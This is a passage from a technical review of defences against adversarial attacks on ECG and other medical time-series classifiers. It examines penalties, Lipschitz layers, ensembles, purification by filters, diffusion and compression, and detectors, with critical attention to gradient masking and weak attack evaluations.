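The noise-to-signal penalty barely reduces clean accuracy and does at least as well as adversarial training in every column. On CPSC 2018, however, its lead over adversarial training under PGD is 17 recordings out of 450, which could be due to chance. The lead also disappears at larger budgets. At a budget of 0.03, the penalised network kept 30% accuracy, while a network adversarially trained at 0.05 kept 47% but classified only 73% of unaltered recordings correctly.

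The choice of β adds more uncertainty. Ma and Liang chose it for CPSC 2018 using a validation set of 45 recordings, where clean accuracy was 73% at β = 0.9, 93% at 1.0 and 67% at 1.1. If the penalty had a smooth effect, accuracy would not rise and fall so sharply over such small changes in β. Repeating the training with different random starts would show how much of the result is due to chance.

PGD also seems to have missed some harmful changes, at least on a simpler, eight-layer network without convolutions. After adversarial training, this network scored 57% on MIT-BIH under PGD but only 24% under SAP, both at a budget of 0.1. PGD could have made any change that SAP made, so 24% is the better estimate. In an earlier paper, *Improve Robustness of DNN for ECG Signal Classification* (2020), Ma and Liang tested a penalised version of the simpler network with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates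 the gradient from the network's outputs on 2,048 randomly altered copies of a signal. The penalised network scored 69% under 20 steps of PGD, 61% under 100 steps and about 51% under SPSA. Adversarial training did better than the penalty under SPSA at budgets from 0.05 to 0.1. The SPSA test used only 810 heartbeats, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a black-box attack that does more damage than a white-box one is a warning sign of gradient masking. The 2021 paper does not repeat the SPSA test.

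The noise-to-signal and Jacobian penalties also slow training, because they contain gradients that have to be differentiated again. Training on CPSC 2018 took 2 hours without a defence, 12 with the noise-to-signal penalty, 24 with the Jacobian penalty and 12 with adversarial training. The penalties' advantage over adversarial training is that they don't tie the network to one type of attack, though the SPSA result shows that this still needs testing.

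### Layers that cannot amplify a change

A penalty only encourages low sensitivity, whereas some layers have a fixed limit on it. Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification*, used such layers in a network called CASLCNet. An ordinary unit adds up weighted inputs, so many small changes can accumulate. A unit in an ℓ∞-distance layer instead compares its inputs with stored values w and returns the largest difference:

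u(x) = maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

If the differences are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the output is 0.6 plus the constant b. Moving every input by 0.02 changes the largest difference by at most 0.02, however many inputs there are. A function whose output never changes by more than its input is called 1-Lipschitz, and a stack of such layers is 1-Lipschitz too.

In CASLCNet, this limit covers only the ℓ∞-distance layers, which classify 512 features that an ordinary convolutional network has extracted from the ECG. The convolutional network can still turn a tiny change in voltage into a large change in those features, so a formal bound on the whole model would need a limit on every layer.

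CASLCNet's other new part, channel suppression, works inside the convolutional network, where each channel responds to one kind of pattern in the signal. Chen and colleagues found that attacked ECGs activated many channels that unaltered ECGs rarely used, so they added a small auxiliary classifier that learns weights for how much each channel matters for each class. The network multiplies the channels by these weights. It uses the weights for the true class during training, and those for the class that the auxiliary classifier predicts after training. An attacker who fools the auxiliary classifier could therefore make the network strengthen the channels that favour the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues report no attack aimed at the auxiliary classifier.

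They summarise robustness in a score, the square root of clean accuracy times the average accuracy over a range of budgets. The table gives this score in per cent under PGD.

| Network and training | MIT-BIH | CPSC 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, ordinary training | 56.79 | 18.42 |
| CASLCNet, ordinary training | 53.04 | 46.76 |
| Standard network, adversarial training | 68.81 | 31.85 |
| With channel suppression, adversarial training | 82.95 | 76.07 |
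| With ℓ∞-distance layers, adversarial training | 85.67 | 50.28 |
| CASLCNet, adversarial training | 91.03 | 83.01 |

The headline scores of 91.03% and 83.01% come from a network trained on attacked signals, using a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified recordings. Without adversarial training, CASLCNet scored slightly below the standard network on MIT-BIH. Chen and colleagues base their claim of strong robustness without such training on CPSC 2018, where the architecture alone helped.

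The CPSC 2018 results have a more serious problem, because PGD missed errors in about a quarter of the recordings at a budget of 0.01. Accuracy under PGD was 84.89%, the same as without an attack, but MI-FGSM, a many-step version of FGSM that carries momentum from one step to the next, cut it to 61.33% at the same budget. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can make any change allowed at 0.01, so the true accuracy at 0.1 cannot exceed 61.33% either, yet the reported accuracy under PGD is 74.67%. Using 61.33% in the formula for all budgets from 0.01 upwards lowers the combined score from 83% to at most 74%, and a stronger attack might lower it much further.

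The ℓ∞-distance layers may be part of the reason. Each unit's output depends on only one input at a time, the one with the largest difference. The gradient from the nine class scores therefore reaches at most nine of the 512 features, which could give PGD a poor direction to follow. On MIT-BIH, PGD was stronger than MI-FGSM, as expected, and CASLCNet kept 85% at a budget of 0.1, compared with Ma and Liang's 72%. However, CASLCNet's better result includes the benefit of adversarial training.

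### Networks without a gradient

In a sign-activation network, each hidden unit outputs only +1 or −1, depending on whether its weighted sum is positive or negative. Yang, Yang and colleagues applied such networks to ECGs and medical images in *Accurate and adversarially robust classification of medical images and ECG time-series* (2020). *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks on 01 loss sign activation neural network ensemble* (2024) sets out the training objective for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

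minimise (1/2n) · Σ [ 1 − sign( yᵢ · (wᵀ sign(Wᵀxᵢ + W₀) + w₀) ) ].

Each correctly classified signal contributes 0 to the sum and each misclassified one contributes 2, so the result is the share of errors, known as the 01 loss. A tiny change in a weight usually changes none of the signs, so the gradient is zero and ordinary training cannot start. The developers instead use coordinate descent, which tries changes to individual weights and keeps those that reduce the number of errors.

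PGD fails here, as it does against rounding, because the gradient with respect to the signal is zero. Shao and colleagues therefore describe the ECG network as immune to traditional white-box attacks. But PGD would also fail against a fragile network whose smooth activations had been replaced with very similar steps, even though nearly all the harmful inputs would remain.

HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the predicted labels, fooled the ECG network, but it needed larger changes than for the other models. The changes were visible, so Yang and colleagues expected that software could learn to detect them. The need for larger changes is better evidence of robustness than surviving PGD, but decision-based attacks like HopSkipJump don't necessarily find the smallest change that works. A white-box attacker might find much smaller changes with BPDA, by replacing each sign function with a smooth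 curve when computing gradients.

A later paper by the same research group, *Accuracy of white box and black box adversarial attacks*, tested PGD on small photographs, two classes at a time. Ensembles of four types of network had accuracies in the mid to high 80s on clean images. Under attack, three fell to nearly 0%, while the 01-loss sign network kept 31%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. The paper attributes the difference to the 01 loss, because a network trained by coordinate descent with an ordinary loss also fell to nearly zero. However, that network also differed in using ReLU units, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of having no useful gradient.

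### Ensembles trained to disagree

Networks trained separately on the same task tend to learn similar features, so one attack often fools them all. Wiedeman and Wang's *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* aims to make three networks use different features. An attack might then fool only some of them, and their disagreement would warn a clinician.

Their first method, feature decorrelation, trains the networks one after another. The first trains normally, and the computer stores the 64 numbers that its last hidden layer produces for each recording. While the second network trains, the method repeatedly fits a linear regression between the two sets of features. It adds a penalty that grows as the regression gets better:

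penalty = log(total variation) − log(variation the regression leaves unexplained).

If one set of features predicts the other perfectly, the regression leaves almost nothing unexplained and the penalty is large. Batches contain only 64 recordings, so the method first compresses one set to 32 random combinations of its features to make the regression feasible. The third network is trained to be decorrelated from both earlier ones. Each network took roughly six hours to train, and decorrelation added only about ten minutes.

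The second method, Fourier partitioning, gives the first network the full ECG and the other two filtered copies that contain different frequency bands and add up to the original. Wiedeman and Wang also tested DVERGE, which alters a recording until one network's internal features match those of another recording, then trains the other networks on the result. It needs these altered recordings throughout training, so it saves little computation compared with adversarial training. It gave no benefit on PhysioNet 2017 and raised accuracy on CPSC 2018 from 33% to 38% at the smallest PGD budget.

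Neither of the less computationally demanding methods improved accuracy under attack much. On PhysioNet 2017 with PGD at ε = 50, decorrelation raised accuracy from 3% to 15%, and the two methods combined reached 6%, compared with 53% for adversarial training. Decorrelation was more useful when added to adversarial training. At ε = 100, it raised accuracy under attack from 10% to 24% but lowered clean accuracy by three points.

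Wiedeman and Wang emphasise the uncertainty estimates instead. Their score is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the three networks' separate predictions. It is zero if all three networks give the same probabilities, even if these are 60% AF and 40% normal. If two networks are certain of AF and the third is certain of normal, it is 0.64. They rescale the score so that the lowest value in training becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. An answer counts as a success if it is correct and its score is below a chosen threshold, or if it is wrong and its score is above the threshold.

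At the largest PGD budget on CPSC 2018, the combined method classified 0.00% of recordings correctly but still scored 76.42%, because wrong answers marked as uncertain count as successes. The score is an average over every uncertainty threshold from 0 to 1. When all the answers are wrong, it equals their mean uncertainty, with values above 1 counted as 1. It therefore does not mean that a hospital would catch 76% of the attacked recordings. The ordinary ensemble scored 48.54%, also with no correct answers, and the adversarially trained one scored 74.52% with an accuracy of 0.94%.

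A wrong answer marked as uncertain is still much safer than a confident one, because a clinician can correct it. But if the ensemble marks every attacked recording as uncertain, clinicians have to read them all, and the classifier saves no work. An attacker who can alter many recordings could use this to overwhelm the staff. On unaltered CPSC recordings, the mean uncertainty of correct answers, calculated from the published figures, was about 0.10 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.20 for the combined method. Clean accuracy was the same, so at a given uncertainty threshold, clinicians using the combined method would probably also have to check more recordings that the classifier had got right.

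Wiedeman and Wang simulated this trade-off on a set of recordings, half of which were attacked, mostly at the smaller budgets. The ensemble classified the cases it was most confident about, and simulated clinicians, who were assumed to be always right, read the rest. On CPSC 2018, the combined method left the fewest errors of all the ensembles. With no attacks, it left slightly more errors than the ordinary ensemble. Real attacks are likely to be rare, so the result without attacks matters more for everyday use.

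The attack maximised only the classification loss and did not target the uncertainty score. This pushes each network away from the correct class but does not require all three to predict the same wrong one. With nine classes, their predictions can easily differ, and the ensemble then reports high uncertainty. An attacker who knew about the score would push all three networks towards one wrong class, such as normal, which would lower both accuracy and uncertainty if it worked. The frequency filters would not stop this, since gradients pass through them. An attack that reduces accuracy to zero could probably make the networks agree as well, so the 76.42% is weak evidence of protection until someone tests an attack that targets both.

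### Training on random distortions

Data augmentation, which trains a network on distorted copies of its data, is a common way to improve accuracy on small datasets. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) uses it as a defence. The five distortions add uniform noise to some samples, add Gaussian noise, set random samples or whole segments to zero, or smooth the signal. The network applies them when classifying new signals as well as during training. One version randomly picks one distortion or none each time. Another, called Average Defence, trains six networks, one for each distortion and one without any, and averages their outputs.

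Han tested both on the UCR archive, a collection of 128 time-series datasets from many fields. The attacks could change each value by up to 0.1. All ran for 1,000 steps except FGSM, which uses a single step. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a network called InceptionTime, and training time as a multiple of ordinary training time.

| Defence | No attack | FGSM | BIM (a close relative of PGD) | PGD | Training time |
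|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 48.6 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 1 |
| PGD adversarial training | 80.7 | 57.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 22 |
| Random choice of distortion | 62.1 | 58.9 | 53.9 | 54.3 | 1.3 |
| Average Defence | 83.9 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 6.5 |

Average Defence did better than adversarial training against PGD but worse against BIM. It also had higher clean accuracy and took 29% of the training time. Its lowest accuracy across the paper's six attacks was 54.3%, compared with 50.9% for adversarial training. Part of the advantage may come from averaging six networks, which tends to help any model. A fair comparison would include six ordinary networks and several adversarially trained ones. Average Defence also has to run six networks for every prediction, which could matter on a wearable device.

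Han argues that the defence works because the distortion changes between one step of the attack and the next, so a gradient computed for one distortion no longer fits. This would make harmful inputs harder to find, but not necessarily fewer. Han reports no test with EOT, which would average the gradient over the random distortions. EOT might lower accuracy only modestly, because the attack's 1,000 small steps with fresh distortions already average out some of the randomness. The test would take little more than extra computing time. The results also provide little evidence about medical signals in particular, since Han reports overall figures for the whole archive.

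### Ordinary noise is a different test

Random distortions do help with the noise that patients and equipment produce. Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) measured how much in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*. They filtered 2,678 ECGs showing normal rhythm, AF or ST depression (a lowered ST segment), then added real recordings of slow baseline drift, electrode movement and body motion. The combined noise had about a third to a half of the signal's amplitude. They then converted each ECG into an image and classified it with a network already trained to recognise photographs.

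The F1 score measures performance by combining missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. With the better of two image types, the network scored 0.79 on clean ECGs. Noise lowered F1 scores by up to 0.18 when the network had trained only on clean ECGs, but by under 0.05 when it had trained on noisy ones. The network trained on noisy ECGs still did nearly as well on clean ones. Adding recorded noise to the training data is therefore an easy and effective remedy for ordinary noise.

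Robustness to random noise does not show that a model can withstand an attacker. Ma and Liang tested the same networks with both random noise and attacks. On MIT-BIH, their undefended convolutional network classified 92% of heartbeats correctly with random noise of up to 0.1. Averaged over noise levels up to that size, it did slightly better than any defended version. PGD with a budget of 0.1 reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%.

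Protection against attacks doesn't guarantee tolerance of noise either. On CPSC 2018, a network adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 0.05 fell from 73% to 59% accuracy under random noise of up to the same size. The undefended network fell only from 80% to 75%, and the network with the noise-to-signal penalty stayed at 83%. Developers therefore have to test for both, using recorded noise at the levels found in clinics and attacks computed on the finished model.

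## Can filtering or reconstructing the signal remove the attack?

Filters do little against a smooth attack on an ECG, because the attack uses the same frequencies as the heartbeat. Generative models, which rebuild the signal instead of filtering it, do better on images and speech, but they lost much of their reported protection when researchers attacked the generative model and the classifier together. No one appears to have published that test on generative models that rebuild ECGs or EEGs.

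Input sanitisation puts a cleaning step g in front of the model f, so the prediction for an input x is f(g(x)). A hospital can add this step to a classifier it has bought and cannot retrain. In principle, the step also works against attacks its developers never trained on.

### Filters, rounding and wavelets

A band-pass filter keeps the frequencies between two limits and removes the rest. A median filter replaces each sample with the middle value in a window centred on it. Given 0.10, 0.12, 0.60, 0.13 and 0.11 mV, it replaces the 0.60 with 0.12, so it removes isolated spikes well. It also removes some of the jumps in a PGD attack. But where a signal steadily rises or falls, the middle value in the window is the middle sample, so the filter changes nothing. It therefore doesn't remove a smooth perturbation on a smooth stretch of ECG.

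Quantisation rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, but this mostly fails to erase changes smaller than the step. Suppose the software rounds to the nearest 0.1 mV and an attacker raises every sample by 0.02 mV. If the voltages are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, about a fifth of the samples cross a boundary and rise by 0.1 mV. The average change is still 0.02 mV, so a model that adds up many samples responds about as strongly as before. On the flat stretches between heartbeats, where the values cluster, rounding may erase the change or enlarge it.

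Wavelet denoising splits a signal into coarse shapes and fine details, sets the small details to zero and puts the signal back together. In the simplest version, the software replaces two neighbouring samples, say 0.42 and 0.46 mV, with their average (0.44) and half their difference (0.02), which is the detail. With a threshold of 0.03, the detail is set to zero and both samples become 0.44 mV. The software then repeats this on the averages to find slower details. An attacker who raises both samples by 0.02 mV changes only the average, so the change survives this stage. Removing it requires thresholding the slower details, which also describe the waves of the heartbeat.

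### Why a filter cannot separate SAP from the heartbeat

The smoothing step in SAP acts as a low-pass filter, and the formula that Shao and colleagues give for its Gaussian kernels shows which frequencies the attack can use. With standard deviations of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 samples, and 300 samples a second as in PhysioNet 2017, the smoothing keeps the following share of each frequency in the raw change:

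| Frequency | Share that passes the smoothing |
|---|---|
| 5 Hz | 94% |
| 10 Hz | 79% |
| 20 Hz | 41% |
| 40 Hz | 17% |

The QRS complex, the main spike of a heartbeat, has most of its energy between roughly 5 and 20 Hz. The slower P and T waves, which come before and after it, lie mostly below that range. SAP can therefore put most of its change in the same frequencies as the heartbeat. A 40 Hz low-pass filter, common on heart monitors, would leave nearly all of that change in place. A 10 Hz filter would remove more of it, but would also flatten and widen the QRS complex. The width of the complex helps to distinguish a beat that starts in the ventricles from a normal one.

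These percentages describe what the smoothing allows. The spectrum of a finished attack also depends on the network and would be easy to measure. An attacker can account for a known filter, as in *ECGadv*'s electrode attack. Gradients pass through a band-pass filter, so PGD or SAP will optimise for changes that survive it.

### Denoising networks on PTB-XL

A denoising autoencoder is a network g trained to recover clean recordings x from copies with added noise n, by minimising the average of ‖g(x + n) − x‖². It learns to remove whatever resembles its training noise, so it may not remove a smooth change that looks like part of a heartbeat. An attacker can also compute gradients through g, because it is differentiable.

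Jia and Liao compared several defences against the SAP attack in their *CPR* preprint of December 2025. They used the PTB-XL dataset and a standard ECG network. The table gives F1 scores.

| Defence | No attack | SAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median smoothing | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| Denoising ("CardioDefense") | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
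| Adversarial training on SAP | 0.795 | 0.712 |

Any effect of median smoothing was too small to distinguish from the variation in its score between runs, which was about 0.055. The denoiser made the results considerably worse. Adversarial training gave the best protection and barely lowered the score on clean signals.

It is unclear how well these figures reflect performance against an informed attacker. Jia and Liao give neither the perturbation budget nor the number of attack steps for this comparison, and they do not state whether they computed SAP through each defence. The denoiser's low score suggests that they did in that case. Otherwise, the denoiser would have had to make attacks computed on the undefended network much more harmful while leaving unaltered ECGs intact. There is no similar evidence for the other rows. An attack on randomised smoothing would also have to average over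 the noise (EOT).

The papers that the preprint cites for CardioDefense and median smoothing are hard to trace, so both methods are best treated as Jia and Liao's own baselines. The reference for SAP gives a title and venue that do not match the published paper. A footer places the preprint in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, but this is unconfirmed, and the footer may be left over from the conference's template.

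### CPR's mask and its proof

CPR, short for causal physiological representation learning, tries to make the network ignore everything except the heartbeat itself. A mask M has the value 1 at samples that belong to the P wave, QRS complex or T wave, and 0 elsewhere. One encoder turns the ECG into a content code, z_c, meant to hold the evidence for the diagnosis. Another produces a style code, z_s, meant to hold the background. A decoder D rebuilds the signal from the codes, and training minimises

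‖(x − D(z_c, z_s)) ⊙ M‖² + α · ‖(x − D(0, z_s)) ⊙ (1 − M)‖²,

where ⊙ multiplies sample by sample and α is a weight. The left-hand term penalises errors inside the mask. The right-hand term makes the decoder rebuild the background without the content code. Training also combines the content of one ECG with the style of another and requires the content code to stay the same.

Jia and Liao offer a proof that the content encoder ignores any change lying wholly outside the mask. They treat the encoder as a weighted sum of samples. Because the reconstruction loss excludes errors outside the mask, they argue that putting weight on background samples does not reduce it. Weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, then shrinks those weights to zero.

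The conclusion holds only if the attacker leaves every P wave, QRS complex and T wave unchanged (δ ⊙ M = 0). SAP has no such restriction. An attacker can also reshape the heartbeat, as SCAR did when it raised the ST segment to imitate a heart attack. The proof therefore does not cover the changes most likely to look like disease.

It is also vulnerable to changes outside the mask. Neighbouring voltages are nearly equal, so background samples just outside the mask can help rebuild samples inside it. For two neighbours on either side of the mask's edge, a weight of 1 on the inner sample adds 1² = 1 to the weight decay penalty. A weight of 0.5 on each adds only 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and rebuilds the inner sample almost as well. Weight decay therefore favours using the background sample, and with a weight of 0.5, an attacker who changes that sample by 0.02 mV moves the code by 0.01.

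Jia and Liao's experiments do not show that the mask provides the protection. A standard network with the mask alone scored 0.533 under SAP, the same as with no defence. A simple version with separate codes scored 0.608 in that experiment, and the full method scored 0.613. Without the consistency constraints, the score fell to 0.273. CPR also uses a form of adversarial training, in which the content code learns to stay the same when a single-step attack alters the ECG. No version in the comparison is described as omitting only this training, so it may account for much of the gain.

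The mask can also hide evidence of AF, in which the upper chambers of the heart produce fine, irregular waves between beats. CPR treats that part of the signal as background.

### ECG-ATK-GAN and the knowledge of its six attackers

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that produces synthetic signals and a discriminator trained to distinguish them from real ones. A defender can replace a suspicious input with the nearest signal that a trained generator can produce. *ECG-ATK-GAN* (Hossain, Kamran and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the discriminator for diagnosis, training it also to classify heartbeats and recognise attacked ones. The method does not clean the signal, so it is closer to adversarial training than to purification.

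They tested it on 19,327 heartbeats from MIT-BIH, scaled to run from 0 to 1, with the same types of attack as in training.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Budget | Published accuracy (%) | Heartbeats classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.2 | 98 |
| FGSM | The network and its gradients | 0.01 | 98.7 | 97 |
| BIM | The network and its gradients | 0.01 | 98.1 | 96 |
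| PGD | The network and its gradients | 0.01 | 98.4 | 96 |
| Carlini–Wagner | The network and its gradients | 0.1 | 98.8 | 97 |
| Boundary attack | Only the predicted class | 0.01 | 93.0 | 86 |
| HopSkipJump | Only the predicted class | Not stated | 71.9 | 44 |

The last column is calculated from the published sensitivity for each class. The published accuracy appears to be the average of four yes-or-no accuracies, one per class. A misclassified heartbeat counts as an error in only two of the four, which halves the error rate. A program that labelled every test heartbeat "normal" would be right about 91% of the time, and under the boundary attack the model did worse than that.

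The boundary attack did much more damage than PGD at the same budget, which is a warning sign that the white-box test was faulty. Hossain and colleagues describe creating the attacked training and test heartbeats before training on the combined data. If so, the white-box attackers had full knowledge of an earlier discriminator, not the one under test, which likely explains the difference between the attacks. The researchers attribute the poor result against HopSkipJump to its very noisy signals, but they state no budget for it, so the result cannot be compared with the others.

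### Diffusion purification: add noise, then rebuild

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic data in small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a purifier, which they called DiffPure. It adds noise to the input and then runs the model from that point to remove the noise. The noising takes a single calculation:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n.

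Here n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level t rises. The denoising then goes back one level at a time:

xₜ₋₁ = [ xₜ − βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n̂(xₜ, t) ] / √(1 − βₜ) + √βₜ · n′.

Here, n̂ is the network's estimate of the noise, n′ is fresh noise, βₜ sets how much noise is added at level t, and ᾱₜ is the product of (1 − β) over all levels up to t.

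Suppose an ECG has a standard deviation of 0.2 mV, the attacker can change each sample by up to 0.02 mV, and ᾱₜ is 0.9. The noising shrinks the attack to 0.019 mV and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.063 mV, over three times as much. The attack still affects the score more, because its changes all push the score in the same direction while the noise mostly cancels out. In the linear model with 1,000 weights of 0.01 per millivolt, the attack lowers the score by about 0.19, while the noise typically moves it by only 0.02. The protection therefore has to come from the denoising. It works if the denoising model rebuilds a typical ECG of the correct class from the noisy signal, instead of one that keeps the attacker's change.

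Adding more noise removes more of the attack, but also more of the patient's signal. In *ADBM* (2024), raising the noise level across the range tested for a five-step version of DiffPure lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.38% to 87.89% and raised robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02%. With enough noise, the purifier produces an image unrelated to the input. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that clean accuracy without any guidance from the input fell to about 10%, the level of guessing.

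### Attacks through the whole image purifier

Computing the gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards instead of storing every step. Under their attack, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. The best defences without diffusion kept about 65%.

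*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) questioned this test because the accuracy of the adjoint gradient depends on the numerical solver. Its attack approximates the purifier with a shorter process and differentiates through that. When Zhang and colleagues used 200 PGD steps with EOT over five draws, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 54.10%. The attack in *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced it to 46.88%, which is 24 points below the original figure and close to the 47% that PGD training kept on the same images at the same perturbation budget, though with a different network. The true figure may be lower, because according to *ADBM* even the improved attacks used incomplete gradients, too few steps or too few draws.

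Some newer purifiers steer the reconstruction towards the original input, so they can add far more noise and still recover the image. Two of them, GDMP and MimicDiffusion, kept 80.27% and 83.59% accuracy when the attacker computed gradients at the defence's own noise level. When Zhang and colleagues computed the gradients at a tenth of that level and left the defence unchanged, accuracy fell to 45.12% and 59.57%. The higher figures therefore came from a weaker attack, even though that attack was designed with knowledge of the defence.

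With Zhang and colleagues' own purifier, DiffAP, accuracy fell only from 91.02% to 82.23%. DiffAP draws completely new noise at each step, and they found that robust accuracy rose with the amount of new noise. A real improvement in robustness would produce this pattern, but so would noisier gradients, and five draws are few to average the gradients over. An independent test with many more draws could distinguish between these explanations.

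### When the purifier compresses the image

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied purifiers that compress an image and then decompress it. These are much faster than diffusion models, so stronger attacks are practical to run. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a budget of 4/255. The fixed attack targets only the classifier. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any attack that used the compressor.

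| Compressor | No attack | Fixed attack | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior (a neural network) | 78.73 | 48.76 | 0.98 |
| JPEG | 70.30 | 65.68 | 0.26 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 44.92 | 7.68 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 59.80 | 19.22 |

The Hyperprior compressor is a clear case of gradient masking. Accuracy was still 78.84% under a PGD attack through the compressor, and the attack was just as effective when random numbers replaced the gradient. Räber and colleagues then used a version of BPDA, in which they trained a second network to imitate the compressor and attacked with that network's gradient instead, and accuracy fell sharply.

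CRDR can be set to produce more or less realistic images. Räber and colleagues argue that realism gives genuine robustness, because a realistic compressor fills in plausible details that cover up the attack. The high-realism setting kept more accuracy in every comparison. But on 5,000 images, its accuracy was 36% after ten PGD steps and 19% after 400, so most of the protection in the shorter test came from stopping the attack early. CRDR also lowered the accuracy of all eleven adversarially trained image models it was placed in front of.

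### An attack on a purifier for sound

Speech, like an ECG, is a series of samples over time, so it is closer to an ECG than a photograph is. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) describes DGAP, a method for protecting models that distinguish genuine from synthetic speech. DGAP purifies a recording lightly and measures how much the model's score changes. If the score changes a lot, DGAP purifies the recording strongly. Otherwise, it passes on the original.

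The adaptive attack ran each recording through the entire pipeline, including the step that decides whether to purify it. It used BPDA, with the identity function in place of the purifier, and EOT with eight draws at each of 20 PGD steps. The table shows the equal error rate in per cent, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the model accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. A lower rate is better.

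| Defence | AASIST, fixed attack | AASIST, adaptive | RawGAT-ST, fixed attack | RawGAT-ST, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.92 | 64.17 | 21.04 | 23.33 |
| Low-pass filter | 12.17 | 30.00 | 17.56 | 19.17 |
| Band-pass filter | 8.75 | 23.33 | 11.71 | 14.17 |
| Quantisation | 4.08 | 16.67 | 9.16 | 20.00 |
| DiffPure | 9.17 | 26.67 | 9.25 | 14.17 |
| DGAP | 4.25 | 25.00 | 4.33 | 13.33 |

The two speech models are AASIST and RawGAT-ST. On AASIST, error rates roughly tripled for DiffPure and rose almost sixfold for DGAP between the fixed and adaptive tests, leaving both with higher error than plain quantisation. On RawGAT-ST, DGAP had the lowest error in the adaptive test, but only by the equivalent of about one recording. The adaptive test used 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings, while the fixed test used 600 of each.

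The adaptive attack beat DGAP mainly by avoiding strong purification. DGAP flagged over 90% of the recordings altered by fixed attacks, but about a third of those altered by the adaptive attack, because that attack kept the score's movement just below the threshold. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or draws could lower the protection further.

Stronger purification can also increase errors. In the same study's tests on separate recordings, purifying every input at a higher noise level raised AASIST's error on unaltered speech from 1.9% to 6.3%, and its error under the fixed attack from 20.8% to 24.4%. The extra noise removed traces of synthesis that the model needed to recognise fake speech.

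### What carries over to hearts and brains

No preprint appears to test diffusion purification of ECGs or EEGs against attacks that use BPDA and EOT, though a medical journal may have published one. The image and speech results suggest that a purifier could keep part of its robustness gain under these attacks. An ECG purifier might do better than one for photographs, because heartbeats resemble one another far more than photographs do, so a model could learn their normal range more precisely.

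The regularity of ECGs also makes purification risky, because a realistic purifier invents plausible details. One trained mostly on normal ECGs could add a P wave to a recording of atrial fibrillation (AF), where the missing P wave is part of the evidence, and so cause the error an attacker wants. Average accuracy on clean recordings could hide this, because fewer than one in ten recordings in PhysioNet 2017 show AF. Developers should therefore purify unattacked recordings and report how many recordings of AF, and of each rare class, the classifier still recognises.

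SAP may be harder to remove by purification than the attacks in the image tests. Its change can look like a slightly different but genuine heartbeat, so a model that pulls inputs towards realistic ECGs is less likely to remove it. Experiments are needed to show whether noise that hides such a change also hides the P wave.

Diffusion is too slow for some hospital uses. On a workstation graphics card, Kayhan and Yan's light purification took six to nine seconds per recording, and the strong version took 24 to 45 seconds. That would be acceptable for a stored ECG waiting to be read, but not for a bedside monitor that has to raise an alarm within seconds.

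A proper test should be easier on ECGs than it was on large photographs, because a 30-second single-lead recording has only 9,000 values, compared with about 150,000 in a typical ImageNet input and 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. If the denoising process is short, researchers could probably compute the full gradient, average it over many draws and run SAP through the purifier for hundreds of steps. They could then repeat the attack using gradients from several noise levels, the change that revealed the weakness of the guided image purifiers.

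## Can a detector catch attacked signals before the model uses them?

Detectors catch many attacks that were not designed to evade them, especially when the change to the signal is large. The main studies on EEG and glucose did not test attacks optimised to fool both the classifier and the detector. On other kinds of time series, such attacks usually escaped detection and still fooled the classifier, though less often. If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false even with an accurate detector.

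A detector leaves both the signal and the model unchanged. It computes a suspicion score, D(x), and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, τ. The system can then withhold the model's answer, ask a clinician or repeat the measurement.

### How a detector scores a signal

A nearest-neighbour detector stores clean signals and scores a new signal by its average distance to the k closest stored ones. Suppose k is 3 and a patient's highest stored glucose readings are 170, 175 and 180 mg/dL. A false reading of 300 is 130, 125 and 120 away from them, so it scores 125. A genuine reading of 120 with neighbours at 118, 121 and 123 scores 2.

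One-class detectors learn a boundary around the clean data. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) lets the user set roughly what share of the training data falls outside that boundary. Deep SVDD trains a network φ to map clean signals close to a fixed centre c, then scores a new signal by its squared distance from c, D(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖².

Another approach is to train an autoencoder on clean signals and detect attacks by its reconstruction error, the average squared difference between a signal and its rebuilt version. The autoencoder should rebuild familiar signals well and unfamiliar ones badly. MAD-GAN, which monitors several signals at once, uses the discriminator of a generative adversarial network.

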